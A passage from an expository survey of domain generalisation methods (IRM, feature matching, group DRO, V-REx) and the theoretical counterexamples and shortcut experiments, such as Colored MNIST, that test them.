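Here x and x′ are independent draws from one environment, and z and z′ from the other. If k is the dot product, this quantity is the squared distance between the two means. With a Gaussian kernel, which decays smoothly with distance, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

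In the liver example, matching means has no effect, because every variable has mean zero. Matching variances rejects exposure, whose variance is 10 at one hospital and 20 at the other. It also rejects the blood test, whose variances are 21 and 41. In general, the feature aX₁ + bX₂ has variance

v((a + b)² + b²) + b²

which is the same at both hospitals only if a and b are both zero. Exact matching therefore leaves a constant prediction.

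Class-conditional matching, which matches the features separately for each value of Y, gives a different result. Among patients with the same liver damage, the blood test has the same distribution at both hospitals, but exposure has a variance of 5 at one and 10 at the other. The method therefore keeps the blood test and rejects exposure, which is the opposite of what IRM does.

Domain generalisation provides no target data to match, so researchers apply these penalties between the training environments. The bound then covers only those environments. Extending it to a new environment requires the further assumption that features matched in training will also match there.

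### Why matched features can still fail

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single input x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 if x is between −½ and 3/2" classifies all source and target inputs correctly.

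A representation that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads the features evenly between 0 and 1 in both environments, so the two feature distributions match perfectly. But source examples have label 1 when the feature is above ½, and target examples have label 1 when it is below ½. Any classifier that is right about a feature value in one environment is wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. The transformation therefore raises λ* from 0 to 1.

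Half of the examples have label 1 in both environments here, so the failure has nothing to do with label proportions. Zhao and colleagues treat unequal proportions in a separate theorem. If the proportions differ by more than the features do, then

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

where d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For the earlier shift from half cows to nine-tenths cows, the theorem says that with perfectly matched features the two error rates add up to at least 7%, which is much weaker than the 40% that simple counting gives. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound isn't always the tightest.

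They also trained domain-adversarial networks on three sets of handwritten or photographed digits. Target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, even as source accuracy kept improving. They attribute the fall to differences in how often each digit appears, but the datasets also differ in style, so these runs alone don't establish that cause.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error in a new domain by the training error plus two terms, one for the change in label proportions and one for the change in each class's features. The label term multiplies the change in each class's share by the error on that class, so new proportions add little to the bound if the classifier does well on every class. The next step, which links the feature term to a training loss, is much weaker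 because it adds the diameter of the whole feature space to the bound. The distance being bounded can never exceed that diameter, so the inequality holds whatever the network learns.

Unlabelled target data can help when class proportions change. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) explains that several methods estimate the new proportions by assuming that each class looks the same as before. For example, suppose a shape detector correctly classifies 80% of cows and 80% of camels, and labels 74% of the new photographs as cow-shaped. If p is the share of cows, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.74, so p is 0.9.

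### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) doesn't compare features at all. It minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over f: max over g of R^g(f)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it increases the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and updates the network on the weighted loss. The loss on any mixture of groups is no higher than the loss on the worst group, so keeping the worst group's loss low protects against every mixture. The method therefore assumes that the new environment is a mixture of the training groups.

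A group can be an environment, but *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines groups by combining the label with a known spurious attribute. In the cows and camels example, if the groups are the two training collections, the pasture rule and the shape rule each have a worst error of 20%. If the groups are the four combinations of animal and background, the pasture rule is wrong about every cow on sand, so the shape rule's worst error is clearly lower. Forming these four groups requires someone to first suspect that the background matters and label it.

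Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO may not help when a network is large enough to fit every training example, including those in the rarest group. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing to improve. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious attribute, ordinary training and group DRO both reached a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training only 25.0%. Early stopping hurt ordinary training, so the fairer comparison is between 88.3% and 41.1%, a gain of 47.2 percentage points.

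In the liver example, every linear predictor has at least as high an error at v = 20 as at v = 10, so group DRO fits only the hospital with v = 20. It gives exposure a weight of 0.048 and the blood test a weight of 0.952, slightly more than the blood test gets under ordinary training (ERM). Subtracting a baseline from each hospital's error, so that a noisy hospital doesn't dominate, would not change these weights much. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the solution still corresponds to some weighted average of the environments' errors, and in this example every such average gives the blood test a weight between 0.909 and 0.952.

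### Equalising the errors

Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start from the idea that a future shift may resemble the differences between training environments but be larger. If a model's error varies across the training environments, it may vary even more in a new one. Their method V-REx therefore penalises the variance of the errors:

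Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + β Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f))

At each step, the algorithm computes the average loss in each of the m environments and follows the gradient of this sum. The gradient from environment e then has the weight

1 + 2β(Rᵉ − R̄)/m

where R̄ is the average error over the environments. If β is large, the weight becomes negative for environments with below-average error, so training makes predictions there worse. Group DRO never does this, because its weights cannot be negative.

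A related version, MM-REx, is group DRO with weights that can be negative, down to a chosen limit. With a limit of −1 in the liver example, the hospital with v = 20 gets a weight of 2 and the other gets −1. This is the same as training at a hospital with v = 30, outside the range of the data.

V-REx selects the blood test in this example. The rule "damage equals the test result" has an error of exactly 1 at both hospitals, while the exposure rule has errors of 10 and 20. The blood test rule is better on both parts of the objective, so it has a lower objective value than the exposure rule for any β. It is also the only linear rule with equal errors at both hospitals, so V-REx converges on it as β grows.

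If v is instead 10 at both hospitals and the blood test's error variance is 1 at one and 100 at the other, any weight on the test makes the errors unequal, and a large β leads to the exposure rule. Krueger and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, equal errors are enough to identify the direct causes of Y if the environments include three different interventions on each input and the noise in Y stays the same. Invariant causal prediction has the stronger requirement that the whole distribution of the residuals match. Krueger and colleagues also report that their method performs poorly when the noise in Y varies between environments, because a bad fit and a noisy outcome affect the penalty in the same way.

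### One example, six answers

The table gives the linear predictor that each objective selects in the original liver example, with every penalty at full strength. The last two columns give the predictor's mean squared error at two new hospitals. At hospital A, v is 100 and the blood test is unchanged. At hospital B, v is 10 and the test's error variance is 100.

| Objective | What should stay fixed | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | Error at A | Error at B |
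|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | The pooled distribution | 0.06, 0.94 | 1.3 | 88 |
| Feature matching | P(Φ(X)) | 0, 0 | 200 | 20 |
| Class-conditional matching | P(Φ(X)\|Y) | 0, 0.97 | 1.1 | 94 |
| Group DRO | The groups, in any mixture | 0.05, 0.95 | 1.1 | 91 |
| V-REx | The size of the error | 0, 1 | 1.0 | 100 |
| IRM | E[Y\|Φ(X)] | 1, 0 | 100 | 10 |

V-REx is the best choice at hospital A and the worst at hospital B, where even a constant prediction does better than four of the six methods. Because the test was equally accurate at both training hospitals, deciding which hospital to prepare for requires knowledge from outside the training data about what is likely to change.

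### Which way the causation runs

One useful piece of outside knowledge is whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study predictors that should ignore some attribute Z, such as the sentiment of a product review. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if changing Z, and whatever parts of the input Z affects, would never change the prediction:

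f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

This condition cannot be checked directly, because nobody observes the same review written with two different sentiments. Veitch and colleagues instead derive statistical patterns that any predictor meeting the condition must show. The pattern depends on the direction of causation.

Suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from the text of a review, ignoring the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion shapes the text, so the label causes the input. The parts of the text that genre doesn't affect still reflect the rating. If ratings differ between genres, those parts can be related to genre overall, but not among reviews with the same rating. The objective should therefore require f(X) to be independent of the genre Z given the rating Y, as class-conditional matching does.

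Suppose the task is to predict how many readers will mark a product review as helpful, ignoring its sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the input causes the label. If sentiment and votes are also related through a common cause, such as the type of product, the right requirement is that f(X) be independent of Z overall. Comparing only reviews with the same number of votes would create a misleading link between sentiment and writing quality, because a negative review may need better writing to get as many votes as a positive one. If sentiment and votes are instead related through data selection, and sentiment does not itself affect helpfulness, the class-conditional requirement applies here too.

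Arjovsky and colleagues describe a related problem with class-conditional matching across environments. Suppose the input determines the label, apart from a fixed rate of random labelling errors, and only the mix of inputs changes between environments. The raw input then already supports an invariant prediction, but for almost any change in the mix, only a constant representation satisfies class-conditional matching.

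Veitch and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, using MMD penalties to enforce each requirement. In one task, they trained a model to predict whether a product had a "Clothing" tag, a label that causes the text, and then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The class-conditional penalty made the model less sensitive to the swaps, while the overall penalty made it more sensitive. In another task, they predicted helpfulness votes, which are caused by the text. The overall penalty gave the best accuracy when the link between sentiment and votes changed. Without a penalty, the model did worse than chance once that link had reversed strongly enough.

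These penalties require a record of Z for each training example, but they need data from only one environment. Z differs from an environment label; in the review data, Z might be the score and the environment might be the website that published the review. Penalties based on Z and those based on environment labels can lead to the same class-conditional requirement, but Veitch and colleagues call this agreement "essentially a coincidence". Their guarantee for new environments assumes that only the spurious link between Y and Z changes, while the causal relationships and the label proportions stay the same.

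## What the theorems rule out

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) was introduced with a guarantee for linear problems, which required many environments, but none for neural networks. From 2020 onwards, several groups studied cases that the guarantee does not cover. Some of their results are counterexamples, in which a method fully satisfies its objective and still picks a predictor that fails in a new environment. Others are positive theorems that depend heavily on their conditions. Most of the results assume unlimited data in every environment, so the failures come from the objective and not from a small sample.

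### A threshold on the number of environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification problem simple enough to solve exactly. The label y is 1 or −1. Each input has invariant features z_c and spurious features z_e (which they call environmental), and both cluster around a centre that depends on the label:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c² I)

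z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e² I)

This is the normal distribution with the given centre and the same variance in every direction. μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e vary. The network receives x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information. For cows and camels, z_c might describe the animal's body, and z_e the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky.

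When f is linear, the result depends on whether the number of training environments, E, exceeds the number of spurious dimensions, d_e. If E > d_e, then except in degenerate cases, every linear representation that meets IRM's constraint with a nonzero last layer ignores z_e. If E ≤ d_e and the centres μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses z_e also meets the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor, so it scores better on IRM's objective.

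For example, two spurious features could have centres at (2y, y) in one environment and (y, 2y) in the other, where y is the label, and each could have a variance of 1. Each feature's relation to the label then changes between environments. But their sum divided by √2 has its centre at 2.12y and a variance of 1 in both environments, so the same last layer is optimal in both. The example can also include one invariant feature with its centre at y, and two equally common labels.

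| Features used | Error in both training environments | Error if the spurious centres change sign |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 16% | 16% |
| Sum of spurious features | 1.7% | 98% |
| Both | 1.0% | 93% |

All three predictors meet the constraint, and IRM picks the last one because its training error is lowest. A third environment centred at (2, 2) would show that the sum varies, but one centred at (0, 3) would not, because its coordinates also add up to 3. The second row is an instance of another theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues. With too few environments, a predictor that ignores the animal can meet the constraint and have a lower training error than the invariant predictor if the combined spurious signal is strong enough.

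For ten invariant and ten spurious dimensions, this theorem requires 11 environments, while the one by Arjovsky and colleagues requires 13. It also shows that ten environments are too few. Nobody knows the number of spurious dimensions, d_e, for photographs, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect it to be far larger than the number of environments. A dataset with four environments would satisfy the condition only if it had at most three spurious dimensions.

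The positive half of the theorem assumes linear mixing, which doesn't hold for images. The failure described in the negative half remains under nonlinear mixing, because any network flexible enough to undo f can also compute the misleading sum.

### Invariant only near the training data

For a nonlinear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues place a ball around each training centre, μ_e and −μ_e, wide enough to contain almost all of that environment's spurious features. They then construct a representation that outputs only z_c inside the balls and both z_c and z_e outside them. The last layer is the one that ordinary training (ERM) would choose. The predictor therefore matches the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data and the ERM predictor everywhere else.

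In high dimensions, these balls can contain nearly all training inputs but almost none from a new environment. Suppose there are 100 spurious dimensions with variance 1, so that a typical input lies about 10 units from its environment's centre. By the theorem's bound, balls of radius 14.1 miss at most about 4 in a million training inputs. If there are three training environments and a new environment's centre is 20 units from each of their centres, fewer than one in ten million of the new inputs fall inside any ball. The predictor then behaves almost exactly like ERM in the new environment, and if the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong about nearly every input there.

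The problem barely raises the IRM penalty, because only inputs outside the balls contribute to the penalty. The bound on the penalty shrinks with the square of the share of inputs outside the balls, and the number of examples needed to detect the difference grows exponentially with d_e. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their results to V-REx and similar objectives.

The key assumption is that the new environment lies well away from the training environments. This is plausible for real data, and it is the situation in which people want to use IRM. However, the theorem proves only that such a predictor exists. There is no obvious reason why gradient descent would find a network that follows one rule inside the balls and another outside them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues also point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the construction needs environments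 that barely overlap, so that the representation can memorise them. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee based only on a low training loss and a low penalty, but it doesn't predict what a trained network will do.

### Errors that cancel in the IRMv1 penalty

Kamath and colleagues give a counterexample in which all four possible inputs occur in training, so no region is unexplored. It is a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit test for IRM. The label Y is 1 or −1. The shape X₁ differs from Y with probability α in every environment, and the colour X₂ differs from Y with probability β, which varies between environments. In their example, α is 0.1, and β is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other.

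Full IRM, which compares the last layer with every possible function of the features, allows only two predictors here: one that always outputs zero, and one that outputs 0.8X₁, the expected label given the shape. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, so it allows more predictors.

To see what else passes, let the predictor output a when shape and colour both equal 1, and b when the shape is 1 and the colour −1. For the two opposite inputs it outputs −a and −b. With squared error, the check in an environment with colour error β becomes

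(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b

Both sides are linear in β, so values of a and b that satisfy the equation for two values of β satisfy it for all of them. Comparing coefficients gives two conditions:

0.9a² + 0.1b² = 0.9a − 0.1b

(a − b)(0.8(a + b) − 1) = 0

If a = b, both are 0 or 0.8, which gives the two invariant predictors. Otherwise, a + b = 1.25, and a and b are 0.956 and 0.294, in either order. These last two predictors use colour, but their penalty is zero in every environment of this family. The table compares the a = 0.956 predictor with the correct values.

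| Input | Output | Expected label, β = 0.2 | Expected label, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1, colour 1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| Shape 1, colour −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The output is too high in the first row and too low in the second. Scaling up all the outputs would increase the first error and reduce the second, and these effects cancel exactly in both environments.

IRMv1 with a very large penalty selects this predictor because it has a lower training loss than the truly invariant one. If β then rises to 0.9, half its mean squared error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. Adding any number of training environments with β below 0.28 does not change this result. The damage is limited to confidence, since all three predictors still give the label that the shape indicates and are therefore right 90% of the time.

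Solving the same equations for other values of α shows that the false solutions exist only when α(1 − α) is at most 1/8, or when the shape indicates the wrong label less than about 15% of the time. The original coloured-digit test set α to 25%, so it could not reveal the false solutions.

The crucial assumption is a linear last layer, which nearly every real classifier has. Arjovsky and colleagues were right that a single multiplier is as general as a linear last layer, but both versions are much weaker than full IRM. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) traces the failure to the restricted condition's use of an average that depends on the environment. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) concludes that the practical versions of IRM will produce a false solution whenever that solution has a lower training loss.

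Exact constraints also fail under sampling error. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which α is 0.25 and shifted each probability by at most 0.005, as a finite sample might. The exact linear version then had only one solution, which was to output zero. A moderate penalty tolerates such errors better, but it also permits some dependence on colour.

### When the invariant features settle the label

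In both counterexamples, the invariant features leave some doubt about the label, and the spurious features help to resolve it. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this is not the case in most datasets labelled by people. Someone who labels a photograph of an animal looks at the animal, so the background adds no information about the label once the animal's shape is known. The paper calls invariant features fully informative when the spurious features add no further information about the label, and partially informative when they do.

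Even when the invariant features fully determine the label, IRM can accept a classifier that also relies on spurious ones. Let the shape s be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let the background g, also 1 or −1 in training, usually agree with it. The score s + 0.5g has the right sign for every combination of s and g, so its error is zero in every training environment and no other last layer can do better. IRM therefore accepts it, however many training environments there are. If g can reach −3 in a new country, a cow with that background scores −0.5 and the classifier calls it a camel.

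Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours the representation with the lowest entropy (roughly, the fewest bits) among those that predict well. If the two shapes are equally common and the background agrees with the shape 90% of the time, encoding both shape and background takes about 1.47 bits, while encoding the shape alone takes 1 bit. The background alone also takes 1 bit but misclassifies 10% of the animals, so the bottleneck selects the shape.

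In other problems the bottleneck selects the wrong feature. Suppose that the label depends, with some noise, on whether two invariant bits are equal, and that a single spurious bit predicts the label better in training. The bottleneck selects the spurious bit, and the invariance constraint is needed to exclude it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the bottleneck with the invariance constraint. In practice they add the variance of the network's output to the IRMv1 objective, because limiting the variance also limits the entropy.

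The exact combination provably succeeds in a linear classification problem with fully informative features and in a linear regression problem with partially informative ones. The classification result requires a gap between the two classes and requires every future value of the invariant features to lie within the range seen in training. The range condition is essential because many boundaries through the gap fit the training data equally well, so if new examples can fall into the gap, no algorithm can identify the correct boundary. Linear regression avoids this problem because a fitted line extends beyond the data.

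Developers cannot check the range condition for a neural network because nobody observes the invariant features directly. The practical version is also less dependable than the theorem. In a linear simulation with fully informative features and three environments, IRM had an error of 45%, and adding the bottleneck reduced it to zero. With six environments, IRM with the bottleneck had an error of 43%, while ERM with the bottleneck had 2%. Ahuja and colleagues attribute some disappointing results on photographs to the choice of penalty weights, which may also explain the 43% error.

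### When the invariant features themselves shift

A predictor that uses only invariant features can still become less accurate when the mix of cases changes. For example, a diagnosis from invariant features might be wrong for 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones at every hospital. Hospital A has 20% hard cases and an overall error of 10%. Hospital B has 50% hard cases and an overall error of 17.5%. At a new hospital with 90% hard cases, the error is 27.5%, although the relation between features and diagnosis hasn't changed.

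*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) calls this an invariant covariate shift and shows that it also interferes with training. V-REx would penalise the correct predictor in the example above, because its errors at A and B differ. On a simplified version of the coloured digits with a shift of this kind, the V-REx penalty was 0.0011 for a rule based on the digit and 0.0004 for a rule based on colour, so the penalty favoured colour. IRM does not have this flaw with unlimited data, but its penalty averages over a whole environment, so it needs much more data to detect violations of invariance that are concentrated in a few examples.

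Wong and colleagues correct for this by weighting each case by how common its invariant features are in the other environment. In the hospital example, the weighted error at A is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5 × 30%, or 5%, and the same products give 5% at B. Even perfect weights would not lower the error at the new hospital. Wong and colleagues prove that in a linear regression model, a predictor with equal weighted errors uses no spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments are not degenerate. The linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues has the same threshold, which is just as hard to meet here with a handful of image sources. The weights also depend on the invariant features, which are what the method is trying to find. The practical algorithm alternates between estimating the weights and training the predictor, and it is not guaranteed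 to converge.

IRM can also fail under a shift when several predictors are invariant. In another example by Kamath and colleagues, the features X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the best prediction from either one alone is 0.3 times its value in every environment. No invariant predictor can use both features. X₂ is zero with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ depends on the environment. The loss is 0.47 for X₁ and 0.47 + 0.09θ for X₂. If θ is negative in all the training environments, X₂ has the lower loss and IRM chooses it. As θ approaches its upper limit of 1/3, X₂ is almost always zero and predicts almost nothing. The difference in loss is small, but the example shows that finding every correct invariance doesn't guarantee the lowest worst-case loss.

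### Conditions under which invariance carries over

Kamath and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose that a parameter θ describes each environment, as β does in the two-bit example, and that the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of θ. The values of an analytic function on any small interval determine it everywhere, as with a polynomial. If there are finitely many inputs and labels, then for almost any two training environments, full IRM allows exactly the predictors that are invariant across the whole family. Their proof for the linear version needs infinitely many training environments.

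The result depends on analyticity. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments that is continuous but not analytic, in which an invariance holds throughout a quarter of the range of θ and fails elsewhere. Hospitals don't lie along a smooth mathematical curve, so an invariance shared by two of them need not hold at a third.

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) examines when the full IRM problem also minimises worst-case risk. Part of its proof uses an extreme environment in which the invariant part of the input has one fixed value and the label determines the rest. Arjovsky's theorem linking invariance to causation likewise relied on a very rich set of environments. Such results support the original idea more than they support IRMv1, which solves a different problem.

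*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) questions whether full invariance is always desirable. In the simple regression model it analyses, IRM discards every feature that is not invariant, including those that would help where the model will be used. The paper proposes learning from a partition of the training environments instead. For example, if a blood test is equally reliable at four hospitals and unreliable at a fifth, requiring invariance across all five discards it, but requiring invariance across only the four would keep it. This helps only if the developer knows that the hospital where the model will be used resembles those four.

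Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that this kind of knowledge is usually missing. They list sufficient conditions for generalisation, such as an invariant representation or training domains that cover every combination of causal and spurious features, and point out that nobody can verify them with only a few domains. They recommend also protecting two necessary conditions: the predictor should be optimal in every training domain, and the representation should keep all the information about the causal features. In their view, methods that force features to match across domains can violate these conditions by discarding useful information.

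Vuong and colleagues, however, assume that one predictor can be optimal in every domain. This assumption holds in the case where shape determines the label, but not in the liver example, where each hospital has its own best predictor.

### Networks that fit every environment

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, identify a problem that affects large networks in particular. They prove that if the training losses in all environments add up to at most δ, then in each environment

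(slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier)² ≤ 2Lδ

where L limits how quickly that slope can change. The left-hand side is the IRMv1 penalty. The reason is simple: a smooth loss that can't go below zero must be nearly flat when it is close to zero. A network that fits every training example perfectly therefore has no penalty at all, whether it recognises cows by their shape, by the grass, or by memorising each photograph.

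The theorem requires only a smooth, non-negative loss, which is standard in training, and a training loss close to zero. Over-parameterised networks (those with more than enough parameters to fit all their data) can meet the second condition. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO also becomes ineffective when the training loss is close to zero.

The larger the penalty's weight, the closer to zero the loss must be. With squared error and outputs near 1 or −1, L is about 2, so a loss of 0.01 allows a penalty of up to 0.04. With a weight of 100,000, a penalty of that size could still dominate training. The theorem is therefore most relevant late in training or when the weight is small. The penalty can have an effect in practice. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* tested five penalty strengths on one task, and all five made a text classifier rely less on actors' names.

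Yoshida and Slavakis propose squaring each example's slope before averaging, then giving extra weight to the environment with the largest result. Squaring first prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. But a network that fits every training example perfectly still has zero penalty, because an example with zero loss also has zero slope. And if labels are noisy, even the correct invariant predictor has a positive penalty.

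### How many domains and how many examples

All these thresholds concern the worst case over every possible environment. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, set the easier goal of an error of at most τ in all but a small fraction of a population of domains. They assume that the training domains are a random sample from this population, and that some predictor in the available class has a reasonably low error in every domain.

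Their answer depends on a quantity they call the domain shattering dimension, d. It is the largest number of domains such that, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error below τ − α on every domain in the first group and above τ on every domain in the second, where α is a chosen margin. A class containing only the pasture rule and the shape rule has a dimension of at most 1, because there are four ways to divide two domains and each requires a different predictor.

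The algorithm picks the predictor with the lowest worst-case error over the n training domains, as group DRO does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of domains where it exceeds the error limit is at most of the order of

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

Dwork and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound for a slightly larger family of domains. Pooled training can fail under the same assumptions because it minimises only the average error. This is also why it produced a model that relied on pasture rather than shape.

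Dwork and colleagues show that d is never much larger than the VC dimension, which measures how many different labellings a class of predictors can produce. A large network's VC dimension far exceeds any realistic number of hospitals, so the bound is useful only if the domains are similar enough to keep d small.

The guarantee assumes that domains are sampled at random, so it doesn't cover a model trained on hospitals in one country and deployed in another. The bound also doesn't require the predictor to use invariant features. If pasture identifies cows well in nearly every domain in the population, a predictor that relies on pasture can meet the target and still fail badly in the few exceptions.

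Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, considers how many examples each domain must supply. For a given accuracy, the proposed requirement has the form

N ≥ A/E + B

where N is the average number of examples per domain, E is the number of domains, and A and B depend on the accuracy and the class of predictors. Going from 5 domains to 50 divides the first term by ten but leaves the second unchanged, so even infinitely many domains could not make up for too few examples in each.

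The proof has a gap because it relies on replacing each domain's best classifier with a single classifier for the pooled data without increasing the average training loss. This replacement can raise the loss but never lower it, so the step is valid only when one classifier is best for every domain. Zheng explicitly allows the best classifier to differ between domains, and the proof doesn't establish the formula for that case.

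## Experiments with a planted shortcut

Theorems about an objective describe which predictors satisfy it, but not which one a network will learn in training. To find out, researchers plant a shortcut by adding a feature, such as a colour, that predicts the label in the training data, and then changing its relation to the label at test time. Since they know which feature is spurious, the fall in accuracy measures how much the network relied on it.

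### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of this kind is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They made each example in three steps.

1. Give the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colours with a probability of 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

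Because step 2 flips labels at random, even a classifier that recognises every digit gets about a quarter of the labels wrong, so an invariant rule can score at most 75%. Colour agrees with the final label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, or about 85% overall, but in only 10% of the test images. When digit and colour indicate different labels in training, colour is right more often, so the most accurate rule for the pooled training data uses colour alone.

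| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Best invariant rule (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The last three rows are averages over ten runs. ERM's training score is above the 85% that colour allows, so the network must also have memorised some individual labels. IRM recovered most of the lost test accuracy, although it stayed six points below the greyscale model, which cannot use colour at all. The greyscale model scores almost the same in training and at test, while IRM drops by four points, which suggests that it still used colour a little. (These scores change a great deal when researchers have to choose the settings without data from the test environment.)

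Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly by plotting how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. The curves for the different environments lay closer together for IRM than for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suggest this is because too few examples fall there to estimate the difference.

This result doesn't show that the task requires IRM's version of invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional matching could in principle solve it equally well, because the mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in all three environments.

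### Regressions with known causes

The same paper's linear simulations are a stricter test in one respect, because the true weights are known and one can compare them with the learned ones. The eight versions come from three yes-or-no choices:

- The model sees either the variables themselves or a scrambled mixture of them.
- A hidden variable either does or does not influence the causes, the target and the effects.
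- The noise that varies between environments is either the noise in the target or the noise in its effects.

Each of the three training environments supplied 1,000 examples. Arjovsky and colleagues measured the error in the weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. IRM beat ERM on both measures. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) rejected most of the true causes, so its weights on the causes had large errors, but it kept the weights on the effects small.

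The comparison puts ICP at a disadvantage, because only one of the eight versions meets its conditions (unscrambled variables, no hidden common cause and constant noise in the target). A hidden common cause also violates an assumption of IRM's theorem, so IRM's results in the four versions that have one are somewhat better than its theory guarantees.

Two years later, several of the same researchers reported less favourable results. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) proposed six small linear problems, each testing a different kind of generalisation. None of the three recent methods tested passed all six.

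### Why networks prefer simple features

ERM relies on colour in Colored MNIST because label noise makes colour a better predictor of the label than shape. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, object that the noise was added precisely to make ERM fail. When shape determines the label, as in most photographs of cows, ERM's failure needs another explanation.

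One candidate explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. A feature that is negative for one class and positive for the other needs one piece. If the classes alternate over seven intervals, the boundary needs six pieces.

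To find out which features a network uses, researchers shuffle one feature among the test examples, which destroys its relation to the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended on that feature, and if accuracy does not change, the network did not use it.

In their image test, each example has a handwritten digit above a photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and 0 always appears with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the photographs had no effect on the networks' outputs. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so they were learnable too.

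A second test shows that the bias can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift. Shah and colleagues combined one simple feature that was right 95% of the time with many complex, seven-interval features that were each always right. Networks trained on both kinds used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Without the simple feature, the same networks reached 100%. Neither ensembles (averaging several networks) nor adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed inputs) made them use the complex features.

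The result for the digit and photograph pairs is not settled. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reanalyses the same data with a spectral method that treats a network's top-ranked components as its most important features. It finds that networks generally do respond to the photographs. It is also uncertain how widely the notion of simplicity applies. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

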